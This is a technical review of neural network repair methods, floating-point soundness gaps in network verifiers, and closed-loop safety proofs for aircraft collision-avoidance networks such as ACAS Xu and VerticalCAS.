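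Whether a repair appears to have side effects depends on which inputs are checked. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked 5,466 correct points that they had sampled in much the same way as the counterexamples. Fu and Li applied the same repair method to HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, and measured accuracy on all the training data. Their specification required a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and the network violated it on 87 linear pieces. Repairing all 87 reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 85.6%. When they repaired only 50 pieces, 8% of the correct pieces in the mirror-image situation, with the intruder on the right, became incorrect.

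REASSURE fixed all 87 pieces in 2.5 seconds, broke none of the mirror-image pieces and kept accuracy at 97.8%. It added about 66 parameters per piece, or about 5,700 in total, to a network that started with about 3,000.

For the foggy digits, each "line" runs from a clean image to its foggy version, so the proof covers every amount of fog in between. Fine-tuning gives no such guarantee, but with the better of its two settings it improved accuracy on unseen foggy images more than provable repair did, and took less time. With the other setting, accuracy on clean images fell by 31 points. Provable repair's advantages here are its guarantee and the lack of settings to tune.

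Local patches may fix little beyond the chosen inputs. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier on 100 images it had misclassified from a test set of 10,000. Accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, and the 100 repaired images account for the whole gain. On a photo classifier with 60 million parameters, they attached the patch near the end of the network and corrected 50 images. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lowered it to 68.9%.

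Provable repair also has uses beyond control and object recognition. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to stop classifiers from discriminating between individuals on sensitive attributes, with results that generalise to as much as 93% of the input space.

### Search-based repair

Search-based repair adjusts a network's weights to improve its results on a set of examples, but it proves nothing, even about those examples. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision transformers. The method scores each weight in one part of the network's final block by how strongly it contributes to a chosen kind of error, and selects the 472 weights with the highest scores. It then generates many candidate values for those weights, mixes and mutates them, and keeps the candidates that fix the most errors while preserving correct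 answers.

Across 18 kinds of error on two standard image datasets, RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of unseen errors of the targeted kind and made 1.5% of previously correct answers wrong. Arachne, an older method, corrected 17.1% but changed only about 11 weights. When Ishimoto and colleagues let a variant of Arachne change as many weights as RepTran, most of the difference disappeared.

A repair with a low break rate can still introduce more errors than it fixes. In RepTran's best case, the repair fixed about 20 of the 21 targeted errors in the test set, but it also introduced errors on about 82 of the roughly 9,100 images that the network had previously got right (0.9%). Such a repair is worthwhile only if the targeted error is much more dangerous than the new ones.

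Ishimoto and colleagues also tested PRoViT, the provable repair method from Nawas, Tao and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. PRoViT guarantees correct answers on the images in its repair set, which held 14 to 56 images in this comparison. The version that uses only a linear program hit the 30-minute time limit on five of the nine tasks from the larger collection. Another version, which starts with brief fine-tuning, finished every task. On average, its repair rate was 5% higher than RepTran's and its break rate 20% lower, but it took 51% longer. A provable repair can therefore also do well in tests, though the proof covers only a few dozen images.

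### Repairing a controller's behaviour over time

All these methods correct outputs for given inputs. But if a controller drives a car too fast towards an obstacle, correcting its last action before the crash does not help, because the mistake came earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide all possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each.

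1. ReachECO computes the reachable set step by step until some part of it becomes unsafe.
2. It looks for a different action at that step that would keep the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again, now planning one step further ahead.
3. A solver combines the corrections into a single controller with one action per cell, staying as close as it can to the original.
4. ReachECO recomputes the reachable set from the earliest step that the changes affect.

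In a simulated cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved that they would never hit the car ahead, given the equations of motion. It changed the action in about 13% of cells. This fell to 8% when Kresse and colleagues also supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. With the same information, two methods based on further training changed 48% and 97%. A REASSURE patch on a different network changed only 1.2%, but the verifier could not handle the patched network's structure, so it could not confirm that the car was safe.

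In another simulation, a car controller completed 1,000 test runs without a failure, but the reachability analysis could not certify it until 39 cells were changed. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or the over-approximation may have been too loose. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables, and they name larger systems as the main challenge.

### Industrial use

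Every repaired network described so far was a research prototype. The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded a project, Engineerable AI (eAI), that tried to bring repair closer to use in driving. Fuyuki Ishikawa of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) led the project's work on repair. NII (2023) identifies the critical problem as regression, in which a fix for one type of misperception makes others worse.

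The project ranked errors by risk. *自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, a poster by Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka on repair for safer automated driving, lists each error with its scene, hazard and risk level. In one example, the network mistakes a pedestrian ahead of the car for a motorcyclist. The repair then concentrates on the riskiest errors.

The repair methods are search-based. A second poster, by NII (2023), describes two steps, finding suspicious weights and then searching for better values. It adds that the faults can shift as the repair proceeds, so an adaptive version keeps repeating the first step. Ishikawa (2023), in *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, a talk on the project's results, reports two cases:

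- **DistRep** repairs each type of error separately and merges the results. It lowered overall risk on an obstacle-detection benchmark that the researchers had defined with industry, in settings where existing methods struggled to make targeted fixes. This was a test on benchmark data, not in a vehicle.
- **NeuRecover** aims to prevent regressions on important cases. Fujitsu demonstrated it in what Ishikawa calls social applications. This took it further into industry than DistRep, but a demonstration does not establish that a repaired network went into a product.

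The project's stated goal was also not a product but proofs of concept in medicine and transport, which it would assess in its final year, according to JST's report for fiscal 2023. Ishikawa presented the tools and their automotive applications at a symposium on the project's results in January 2025 (*AI Performance Alignment*, 2025). RepTran, supported by the same grant, continues this work, but its tests used only standard image datasets.

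No product that runs a repaired network turned up in three arXiv searches, one limited to papers since June 2025, or in a web search on eAI. The searches did not cover news reports, and a manufacturer could repair a network without disclosing it.

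## Whether a proof holds for the program that runs

Nearly all the proofs described so far assume that the network is computed in exact real arithmetic. An onboard computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. The proof holds for the program only if this difference is too small to violate the proved property, and most verifiers don't check that.

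### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and scale them up or down as needed. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. Just above that, the available numbers are 2 apart. 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2⁵³. The result of a sum then depends on where the brackets go:

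(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2

The 32-bit format, the usual one for neural networks, already loses the 1 at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

Each unit in a network may add thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the software library, the processor and the number of tasks running in parallel, and it can change between runs. ONNX, the file format in which the yearly competition distributes its networks, does not specify the order.

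Ordinary networks rarely contain numbers as large as 2⁵³, but small rounding errors can still violate a property that holds with no margin. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.3) never exceeds 0.3 in exact arithmetic. At x = 1, a 64-bit program computes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, then 1 − 0.7, and returns 0.30000000000000004. The program therefore violates y ≤ 0.3 even though the network satisfies it. Both satisfy the looser bound y ≤ 0.31 at this input.

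### Counterexamples to a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which errors like this overturn a proof. They trained two small classifiers to resist changes to their inputs, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. They checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that hands the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi. The search had three steps:

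1. Darken an image that the verifier had passed until it only just passes.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted variation of that image that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Alter small patches of this variation at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and keep the alterations that push the network towards a wrong answer.

They tested 32 images from each set in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, using five ways of computing convolutions, the sliding-window sums in image networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running program labelled differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. This happened in half of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast but less accurate method, and in about a fifth of the cases that used the other four.

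The networks were ordinary, but the search picked out images whose proofs had almost no margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, passed 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left a margin that happened to cover the rounding error.

An attacker who also designs the network can remove that protection. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one class always scores 0 in exact arithmetic and the other always scores 10⁻⁷. CROWN correctly proved that the second class always scores higher. In all five implementations, rounding raised the first score above the second for some inputs.

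### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, ICML 2025) separates two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can return, given its number format, rounding rule and every order of addition it might use. When the order varies between runs, one input can have several outputs, and the property being verified has to hold for all of them.

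Many verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough for practical soundness. Suppose a verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. A program that adds the ones to 2⁵³ separately returns 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. If the verifier uses the program's order of addition, precision and rounding rule, its interval will contain the program's result. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

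They then built digit classifiers with hidden faults. Each contains a detector, a unit with constant inputs whose sum depends on how the computer adds. With one result, the network labels 98.11% of test images correctly. With the other, further units shift every class score by one place, and accuracy falls to 0.11%.

They used eight environments to run the three networks that detect the order of addition. Each environment combined one of two software libraries, an ordinary or graphics processor, and a batch size of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks and on one that detects precision. In the table, L is the number to which adding 1 has no effect, either 2²⁴ or 2⁵³.

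| Detector | Sum | Fault appears if the sum is | Environments with the fault | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | L + 1 − L | 0 or 1, depending on the version | All with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | L in four parts, + 1, − L in four parts, repeated 15 times | Anything but 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 512 small numbers totalling 2, + L − L | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
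| Order 3 | 512 ones, + L − L | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition. Each verifier checked 100 images, none of which was robust. The configurations that missed a fault typically reported 97 images as robust, the same number as for the classifier without the fault. MIPVerify and MN-BaB caught Order 1 by accident, because the computers running them triggered the fault.

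These results show what a dishonest supplier could do, but they do not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network trained in good faith. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors' huge weights are easy to spot, although an attacker could spread them over several layers. The Order 3 fault never appeared in practice. For an honest developer, the most useful finding is probably that changing the batch size can change the arithmetic. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the Order 1 network was almost always wrong on single images but 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. Developers normally choose a batch size for speed, and a test on batches of ten would have missed the fault on single images.

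### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested ordinary and sabotaged networks with the same certifier. Tobler, Syeda and Murray had already formally verified this certifier, which computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the gap between two class scores can change per unit of change in the input. An image passes if its gap m is larger than L·ε, where ε is the size of the permitted change. With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for example, the image passes because 2 > 1.5.

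The test networks were 32-bit classifiers for digits, clothing (the Fashion MNIST images) and CIFAR-10 pictures. Murray ran three searches:

- **Ordinary networks, any input.** Counterexamples existed for all three networks, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. The usual limits are 0.141 to 0.3.
- **Ordinary networks, real test images, usual limits.** The search found no counterexamples.
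- **Sabotaged networks, real test images, usual limits.** Murray added a constant of one to four million to each unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and the certifier's constants stay the same. The search refuted 24 certificates for digits, 204 for clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

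The sabotaged digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed the change. For the ordinary networks, the evidence is reassuring but limited, because the search could have missed counterexamples and the networks are small classifiers rather than controllers.

Murray also developed a check that takes rounding into account. A rounded program has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and subtracts two allowances for rounding, one for the original image (E₁) and one for every permitted variation of it (E₂):

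m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

In the example above, the image still passes if the two allowances total less than 0.5. The method calculates them by tracking the largest possible error through the network layer by layer, and it also checks that no number grows too large for the format. For a sum of n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for results near zero, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. This bound holds for any order of addition. For a 32-bit version of the Order 3 detector, it is about 1,000, which exceeds the error of 512 that an unfavorable order produces.

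This generality lowered the share of images certified from 46.1% to 18.9% on the CIFAR-10 classifier, and by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on the other five classifiers. The CIFAR-10 figure rose to 33.0% when Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured differences to tighten the allowances. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and took a few milliseconds per image.

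The method certified nothing in the 16-bit format, where u is 2⁻¹¹. At that precision, the rounding-error bound for a sum of 3,072 products, one for each input value of a CIFAR-10 image, is about 350% of their total size. The method works only for fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU, and it assumes standard rounding. The computer-checked proofs cover the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

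### Verifying the code instead of the model

Another approach is to verify the program's source code, which specifies the number format and the order of operations. Software verifiers look for errors in ordinary C programs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Edoardo Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks. They knew whether each property held or, in some cases, relied on other verifiers' answers.

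The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A verifier that works with real numbers would prove that the function never decreases, even though the code violates this property.

With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers gave correct answers in 11% of runs and incorrect answers in 3%. In the remaining runs, they ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error, or gave no verdict. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but was wrong on 121 others. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no incorrect answers, though all the paper's authors help to develop it. Most of the incorrect answers were false alarms. Only PeSCo declared faulty programs safe, which it did ten times.

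Network size was the main obstacle. On 296 control problems taken from the verification competition, with networks of a few hundred units, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 programs but made ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114 and made none.

Manino and colleagues also tested ordinary controllers while preparing the programs. They took 208 properties that competition verifiers had found violated, translated the networks into C, and reran the counterexamples. The C program violated the property in 206 cases. This suggests that most violations in such small networks are too large for rounding to remove. It is weaker evidence about proofs, because the team could not confirm the "safe" verdicts in the same way.

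### Integers, certificates and predictable code

Integer addition gives the same answer in any order, provided that no sum grows too large for its format. If a network uses 8-bit integers for its weights and inputs, each product is at most 16,384 in size, so 3,072 of them add up to at most about 50 million, well below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. The program still has to round when it scales a layer's results back to 8 bits, but developers can fix the rounding rule in advance and include it in the proof.

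Jia and Rinard propose a related scheme for floating-point hardware. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding each result to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than half of s₀s₁. They did not test the scheme, and they noted that researchers had studied training and verification much less for quantized networks, which use such coarse steps, than for ordinary ones. The proof also has to cover the integer version of a network, because converting a finished network to integers changes its function, just as rounding the repaired weight of 4/3 broke the limit again.

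Proof certificates address a different weakness, errors in the verifier, which have also led to wrong answers in the yearly competition. The verifier supplies a record with its verdict that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network and y ≤ 0.6, the record would list the split at x = 0.5 and the equations that rule out y > 0.6 on each side. The checker only confirms that the two cases cover the whole range and redoes the arithmetic in exact fractions, which requires no search.

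A certificate of this kind still describes the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so a certificate for the running program would also have to account for rounding. The certifier that Murray tested had been formally proved correct, yet some of its certificates were false for the running program. The checker must also be reliable. Tools in the competition for software verifiers are asked to support their verdicts with evidence, which other software verifiers check. Manino and colleagues considered those checks too unreliable for neural network code, so they compared the verdicts with known answers instead.

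The remaining option is to make the program predictable enough for a verifier to copy its arithmetic. Code generators such as onnx2c and keras2c, both used by Manino and colleagues, can help by turning a network file into plain C for small processors. When that C runs as a single task, the source code determines the order of addition, as long as the compiler keeps it. Code generated for avionics would also need predictable running time and memory use. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to depend on strong assumptions of this kind about the environment, but they did not build one. All the experiments in this section ran on laptops, workstations or servers, not on avionics computers.

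Making a network's arithmetic reproducible can also slow it down. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking that another computer ran a network correctly, reports that libraries with reproducible results are significantly slower and take significantly more engineering effort. Its protocol instead accepts any result within an error limit set for each operation.

### What a certifier would need to know

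To judge whether a proof applies to a particular program, a certifier would need the following details from the developer:

- **Number format.** This includes the format of the stored weights and of every intermediate sum, since some hardware multiplies in one precision and adds in another.
- **Summation order.** The developer should state the batch size, the number of parallel tasks, the method used for convolutions, and whether two runs always give identical results. If the order is undocumented, measurement tools such as FPRev can recover it from a running system.
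- **Compiler.** The version and settings determine whether the compiler may reorder additions, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice.
- **Processor.** The certifier needs to know its rounding rule and whether it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. TensorFlow, another common library, did the latter in 32-bit arithmetic, so Murray ran the networks with other software.
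- **Mathematical functions.** The C standard leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to each library, so two libraries can give different answers.
- **Margin.** The developer should report the smallest margin in the proof and a bound on the program's rounding error. If the margin is larger, the proof survives the rounding.

These details also determine whether a proof still holds after an update. A new compiler or processor may invalidate a proof that follows one exact sequence of operations, even if the weights have not changed. A proof based on an error bound that covers every order of addition remains valid as long as the updated system meets the bound's assumptions about precision and rounding.

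## Proofs about whole aircraft encounters

A network can satisfy the specification "advise a turn when an intruder is near" at every moment and still let the aircraft collide if it alternates between strong left and strong right each second. The heading then swings out by 3 degrees and back, and the aircraft flies almost straight on. At 200 feet per second, 30 seconds of alternating turns move it about 160 feet sideways, while 30 seconds of turning one way would move it about 3,800 feet. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the alternating turns would not prevent one with an intruder flying straight at the aircraft at the same height.

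Each advisory in this example is acceptable on its own, so checking advisories one at a time against that specification would not find the fault. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, so a proof has to cover the whole encounter.

### Forwards from the start of the encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute the reachable set forwards in time. They built two open-source systems to test the method. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, like an early version of ACAS Xa, the system for large crewed aircraft. HorizontalCAS advises turns, like an early ACAS Xu. The method has five steps:

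1. Divide all possible encounter states into small boxes, called cells, and start with the cells in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each cell in the current set, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
3. For each of those advisories, use the equations of motion to bound where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. Put every cell that overlaps those bounds into the next set, along with the cells where a new intruder could appear.
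5. Repeat until the set includes a near mid-air collision or stops changing. If it stops changing without a collision, the system is safe for all time under the assumed motion.

Suppose a VerticalCAS cell covers a level intruder 100 to 110 feet above an ownship that is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the network advises a descent and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s², the intruder will be 104.1 to 116.1 feet above the ownship one second later. If the network might also advise a climb somewhere in the cell, the next set must also include gaps of 91.9 to 103.9 feet. The method treats both advisories as possible throughout the cell and expands both results to whole cells. The computed set is therefore an over-approximation and may include collisions that cannot happen.

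For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed an intruder in level flight and a pilot who responds at once. They proved that the aircraft would be at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. When they allowed the pilot's acceleration to differ from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet, and at 6 ft/s² the proof failed.

The proof also failed with a three-second pilot delay, for much the same reason as in the alternating-turn example. When the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an earlier advisory, climbs past the intruder, and the network then reverses its advice. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal made the proof succeed again.

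The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 processor-hours, compared with 5.5 for VerticalCAS. It assumed fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. It also assumed that the intruder flew straight and that the ownship turned at exactly the advised rate without delay. Under these conditions the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed if the turn rates varied even slightly, so Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more readily. The new networks were provably safe when both aircraft's turn rates could vary by 0.2 degrees per second.

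The method did not prove safety for aircraft of equal speed. In general, it cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into a collision. The proof also failed when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5%. In many cells the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever it had advised before, so the analysis could not rule out endless alternation between the two.

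### Small drones and ten selected encounters

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, applied the forward method to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They trained 50 networks on an early prototype of its table. They again assumed a straight-flying intruder, exact and immediate turns, and fixed speeds, this time 186 and 142 feet per second. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart.

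They also tested local robustness on samples of the input space. The median network gave a stable advisory in 99.7% of the sampled volume, but one network did so in only 67%. The encounter proof still succeeded, because an aircraft can stay safe even if a small input change sometimes changes the advisory. Engineers had already flight-tested the table version of ACAS sXu, and Irfan and colleagues mention plans to flight-test the networks, which were still research prototypes.

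Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, returned to the original ACAS Xu design. They defined ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases, and analysed each with two reachability tools. Both tools found all ten safe. The results cover few situations, however:

- Each encounter had exact speeds and headings, and only the ownship's starting position could vary. One tool allowed 100 feet either way, and the other allowed 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other.
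- The aircraft were always at the same height, so the analysis used only five of the 45 networks.
- The networks gave an advisory every two seconds, whereas the other analyses of turn advisories assumed one every second.

This is much stronger than ten simulations, but it leaves most of the networks' operating range unexamined.

### Backwards from the collision

Two members of that team went on to analyse the full range of speeds and approach angles. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, start from the collisions and work backwards:

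1. Round each state to a coarse grid before the network sees it. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Because the network can now receive only a limited number of different inputs, running it on each one replaces the verifier.
2. Divide all the collision states into pieces. The first grid gave 1,267,200.
3. For each piece and each possible last advisory, move both aircraft back by one second. For a steady turn, this calculation is exact.
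4. Run the networks on the rounded states found there, and keep only the states in which they would really have given that advisory.
5. Repeat until no states remain, which means that the piece is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the networks' range. In that case, an encounter exists that starts normally and ends in a collision.

The program then replays the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, it makes the grid finer and tries again.

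The assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the ownship followed each advisory exactly and at once. Even so, on a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | Final horizontal separation |
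|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crossing from the left | 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | 309 ft |
| Intruder overtaking from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, heights converging | 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | 498.5 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 s | Under 500 ft |

In the crossing encounter, the network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft still collide. By Bak and Tran's equations of motion, a steady strong left turn from the first alert would have kept the ownship more than 4,000 feet from the intruder's path. The collision was therefore avoidable within the existing range, although Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve the problem.

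The overtaking encounter is more worrying because the network caused the collision. Based on the starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight, but the network turned it back into the intruder's path.

The encounter with the fast ownship breaks the 500-foot limit by only 1.5 feet. In the encounter with the slower intruder, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input the likely cause of the collision.

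In the three encounters at equal height, the software uses only the five networks for zero time to loss of vertical separation. All five had passed φ3 and φ4, the properties that forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead.

Random simulation would have found only some of these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, nearly all with a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. In 150 million simulations, they found no collision with an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 390 feet per second.

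They also proved safety for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covers the system with rounded inputs, so it applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks, so the proof could miss a collision. The four counterexamples do not depend on either simplification.

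### Proofs without a time limit

Another approach is to find a condition on single advisories that guarantees safety for the whole encounter. Genin and colleagues did this with critical states in their two-dimensional game. For vertical manoeuvres, Jeannin and colleagues had earlier defined an advisory as "safeable" if, after following it until the next one is due, the ownship can still avoid a collision by reversing or strengthening the manoeuvre. If the network always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an encounter that begins in a safeable state stays safe.

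Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, translated this condition into 42,032 Reluplex queries about nine VerticalCAS networks. They found 3,957 counterexamples. In about two thirds of them, the network advised "clear of conflict". Some of the others were less alarming, because the condition requires the network to switch its advice from climb to descend at one exact point, which no approximation can be expected to do. A counterexample therefore doesn't always lead to a collision.

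*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general version of this approach. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving what is true after every possible run of a program that controls a physical system, with the system's motion described by differential equations. The method first uses this logic to prove that a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state, keeps the system safe indefinitely. A network verifier then checks that the network always chooses an allowed action.

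Their running example is a car approaching a slower one. Let p be the gap, s the closing speed and B the strongest braking. The car can still stop closing in time if p ≥ s²/(2B), and the envelope has to preserve this condition, which is called an invariant. With s = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres. If the network decides every 0.1 seconds, keeping the same speed until the next decision uses up 1 metre. The envelope therefore allows this at a gap of 12 metres, which leaves 11, but not at 10.5, which leaves 9.5. The verifier has to prove:

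for every state x in the invariant, the envelope allows N(x) in state x.

This is a network-level property, but together with the proof about the envelope it implies that the car never crashes, however long the trip.

Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and this condition contains s². N³V, a tool built by Teuber and colleagues, encloses nonlinear terms like this one between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to a standard verifier. It then checks every apparent counterexample against the original formula, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

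They applied it to VerticalCAS, using Jeannin and colleagues' envelope and a level intruder. VerticalCAS has one network for each previous advisory, and they tested eight of the nine. The networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe for unlimited time, and the other six were unsafe. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reversed it to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. Checking each network took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours on a laptop processor.

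The two safe results have important limits. The analysis left out every "clear of conflict" advisory, the kind behind most of the counterexamples Julian and colleagues had found. When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search found collisions for those two networks too.

These findings do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer used smaller networks and followed only encounters that start far enough away, so their analysis leaves out states that the networks' advice would avoid. Teuber and colleagues included every state from which the envelope can guarantee an escape, whether or not a normal encounter could lead there. Their condition is harder to meet, but it covers an intruder that first appears at close range.

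### What the results mean for the approved system

None of these networks was ever the certified system. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of how such systems gain regulatory acceptance, ACAS X still makes its decisions with a table, and neural networks appear only as recent research on compressing it. The surrounding software averages the scores over several possible intruder states and adds penalties during flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground. If both aircraft carry such a system, one can send the other an instruction not to turn left or not to turn right. Bak and Tran modelled none of this, so the collisions they found do not show that any aircraft in service is unsafe.

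For the same reason, the successful proofs do not show that the approved system is safe. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS remain research examples. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses them to test a design that pairs networks with a lookup table.

The counterexamples are also weak evidence about the tables the networks learned from, because Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters with those tables, which might have advised different turns. The jump at 180 degrees is probably specific to the network, since a table can store the same scores for both ends of the range. Other failures could come from the tables. Teuber and colleagues note that an earlier analysis by Jeannin and colleagues had shown that the original ACAS X proposal, which did not use a network, was unsafe.

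Irfan and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running their reachability analysis on both the networks and the early ACAS sXu table. The table below gives the horizontal separation, in feet, that they could guarantee. A figure under 500 means the proof failed.

| Turn-rate variation (degrees/s) | Any starting height: networks | Any starting height: table | Same height: networks | Same height: table |
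|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 | 541 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922 | 485 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 | 460 |

In these tests, the networks could be proved safe whenever the table could, and in some cases when the table could not. This is good evidence that compression did not make the system harder to verify at the speeds tested. It does not show that the networks keep aircraft further apart, because the figures are guaranteed minimums from an over-approximation, and the method may give looser bounds for the table.

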